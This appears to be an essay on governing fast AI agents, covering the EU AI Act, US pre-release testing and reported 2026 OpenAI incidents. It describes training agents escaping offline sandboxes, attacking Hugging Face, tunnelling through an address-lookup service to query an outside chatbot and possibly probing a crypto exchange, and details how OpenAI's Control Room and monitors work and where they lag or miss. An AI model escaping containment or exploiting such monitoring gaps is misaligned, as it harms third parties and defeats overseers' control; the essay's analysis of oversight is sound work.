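Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries, that its risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market, and that we can tell who is responsible for which part. All of these assumptions hold less well for an agent that picks up new tools and permissions as it works. Gardhouse and colleagues want policymakers to change their approach soon.

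Nannini and colleagues are more willing to work with the existing rules, though they conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet them. They also warn that an agent could learn to evade oversight through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. They advise developers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This seems sensible whoever is right about the Act, and with such an inventory Crane might have known what PocketOS's access key could do.

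According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, and the technical standard on human oversight was still a working draft.

Assigning a human overseer may also lead to unfair blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which operators with only limited control took much of the blame. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to particular people. If an agent takes ten actions in 45 seconds and one does serious harm, the assigned overseer is the obvious person to accuse, even if she had no chance to stop it.

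The Act offers her a partial defence. Because the developer must make effective oversight possible, a system that nobody could have stopped in time may itself be unlawful. The organisation that appointed her must also give her the training, authority and support she needs. But she would have to show what she saw and when, and the developer and her employer will usually hold the records of this. It would be fairer if a company had to show, before putting somebody in charge, that a person in that role can stop a test action.

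### Thirty days before release

US policy covers the release of whole models, so its delays are much longer. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Yellow's *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release* reports that OpenAI agreed to this that week and that critics considered the voluntary arrangement too weak.

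The order by itself gives the government early information but no right to prevent a release. It disclaims any licensing requirement, as Lawfare (2026) explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A company could in principle wait the 30 days and then release the model regardless of what the testers found.

The government had a stronger power in export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored the models 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

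A company now has good reason to take a tester's warning seriously, because withdrawing a model that customers already rely on harms it far more than launching late. OpenAI's limited release looks like a concession that an impatient government makes to the House of Lords. But OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, and a company that fears a disaster would listen to a credible warning even if the government could do nothing. The stopping power probably accounts for much of the window's influence, but we can't tell how much from two companies.

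The window also makes the stopping power more effective. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents, so it can withdraw them at any time. But if a company publishes a model for anyone to download, an order two weeks later can't retrieve the copies, so only a review before release can prevent them from spreading. Similarly, American merger agencies hardly ever challenged small deals after they stopped receiving advance notice of them.

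Unlike those agencies, the Commerce Department can act without going to court first, which is faster but leaves more room for mistakes or favouritism. Outsiders can't easily check for either. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't count how many releases the department has delayed or changed.

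### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times by its own decision. The first pause followed an internal test of hacking skills in July, when its agents escaped an environment meant to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, after an internal service the agents were misusing failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) says that the company discovered the attacking agents and moved to shut them down on 20 July.

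OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, starting in late July, on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, it announced this pause and a hold on its largest planned training run in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had also introduced a rule for when monitoring software reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the report is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

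This default is well designed because doubt leads to a stop, but it still depends on people to carry it out, which mattered in the next incident. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the service that translates web addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* gives the timings from OpenAI's incident report. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

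If this was a top-priority alert, the teams took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. They knew about the problem almost from the start, so better detection would have saved only a few minutes. Like Knight Capital's staff, they needed a reliable way to stop first and investigate afterwards.

The second pause lasted until 1 October and covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI would end it only after engineers had confirmed that they had closed the gap and had then tested the system with further simulated attacks. The company also abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted with internet access blocked.

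The pauses were useful because engineers made repairs while the models were idle. During the second pause, they added two independent layers of network blocking. But the first pause had ended with the September gap still open, so two weeks of repairs and testing did not guarantee that the environment was secure.

### Thirty-five seconds from the order

OpenAI has since built a central stop system, which it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

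1. A person or a monitoring system decides that a job should stop, and the job's identifier goes to Control Room.
2. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If it doesn't, the software refuses, and the agent can't continue.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. OpenAI is trying to remove that lag. The stop doesn't depend on the code that individual researchers write. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects all requests from the jobs Control Room covers, so an agent would gain nothing by disabling it.

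The 35 seconds start when the order arrives, which may be long after the first harmful act. In the September incident, a person acknowledged the alert up to 18 minutes after the agent's first unauthorised query. An order through Control Room at that point would have ended the run about 35 seconds later and saved nearly two and a half hours. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would have made little further difference, because noticing the problem and acknowledging the alert would have taken 97% of the time between the first unauthorised query and the stop.

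Many agents working together can still do a lot in thirty-five seconds. OpenAI used 10,000 of them on one mathematical problem. If each acted every 4.5 seconds, the average interval in Claude Code's records, they would take about 78,000 actions before the stop took full effect. Control Room can't undo those actions, and a program that an agent has already started on another computer might keep running.

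### Who can stop OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. A Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and top management can approve or reject its recommendations, so the group can't impose even a short delay if management disagrees.

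The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has more power. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general set out terms for OpenAI's restructuring that let the committee require safeguards, including halting a release. Management can't overrule the board it answers to, although the full board presumably could overrule its committee.

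Those powers concern releases, but both 2026 escapes happened during research, before any release decision. The committee also oversees research decisions, but that doesn't necessarily include a right to halt a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models, which would fill part of this gap. OpenAI still only hopes to work towards safety cases, which are full evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable.

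OpenAI can also rewrite many of these rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, and OpenAI says it will keep revising the Preparedness Framework, which in places goes further than the law requires.

### Agents too fast for live review

OpenAI justifies its strict controls on research partly on the grounds that training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. Few people now propose live human review of every action, but people disagree about what should replace it.

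Baum and colleagues want people to set limits on agents in advance, and they compare this to managing an employee. A manager sets goals and constraints, leaves the employee to work and then assesses the result. The employee also picks up unwritten expectations from co-workers, and the manager can ask whether he understands why something matters. An agent has no such background, and talking to it may not change its behaviour, so its owner has to make those expectations explicit.

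Setting limits in advance can create an illusion of control. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules did worst and still felt highly in control. Defenders of advance limits can reply that the owner should inspect the agent's work and revise the rules. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures in writing the rules, translating them for the agent, following them and inspecting the results, which helps show what needs fixing and who is responsible. They also argue that the owner should answer for the outcome even if she wasn't at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. That is reasonable if she chose the limits, but it would be unfair to an employee who was given a stop button and someone else's rules.

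Revising the rules after a failure comes too late if the failure is irreversible. Actions that could cause such a failure need a technical limit, one that works even if the agent misreads its instructions. Cutting the network connection is one such limit, though the agent in September got around a limit of this kind. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to break out, hoping to find the next gap before an agent in training does.

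The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a non-binding statement of research priorities, favours human approval at chosen points. The usual objection is that agents can do harm between those points and that people approve out of habit. In Yan's experiment, asking people less often didn't make them stricter. The better reply is to ask about larger decisions, such as plans, which Claude Code's users reject far more often than individual actions. OpenAI's stage reviews apply the same idea to whole models. Their timing is sensible because a model that staff can use may have access to the internet and the company's messages and source code, but they can't catch an escape that happens before the first review.

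Other AI systems can monitor agents continuously. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that analyze a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to larger models, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning, and serious alerts go to people. The company estimated in August that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. OpenAI also normally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to let an automatic reviewer check risky operations.

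Critics worry that a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches. It may also depend on that model writing its intentions down, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model is easier to monitor when it does. The detectors that read internal activity partly address this, since they don't rely on what the model writes. The September incident also counts in favour of monitoring, because the software detected the escape within 15 minutes and the failure came afterwards.

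One success doesn't show how many escapes the monitors miss. In June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government statistics site, and the authorities heard about it only in September. That happened before OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training that involves tools, so it is weak evidence about the newer system. Kahn reports more relevant evidence, from the research firm Transluce, that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If it did, either the monitors missed the attempt or OpenAI had not yet disclosed what they found. Outsiders could tell which only if someone independent could see the alerts.
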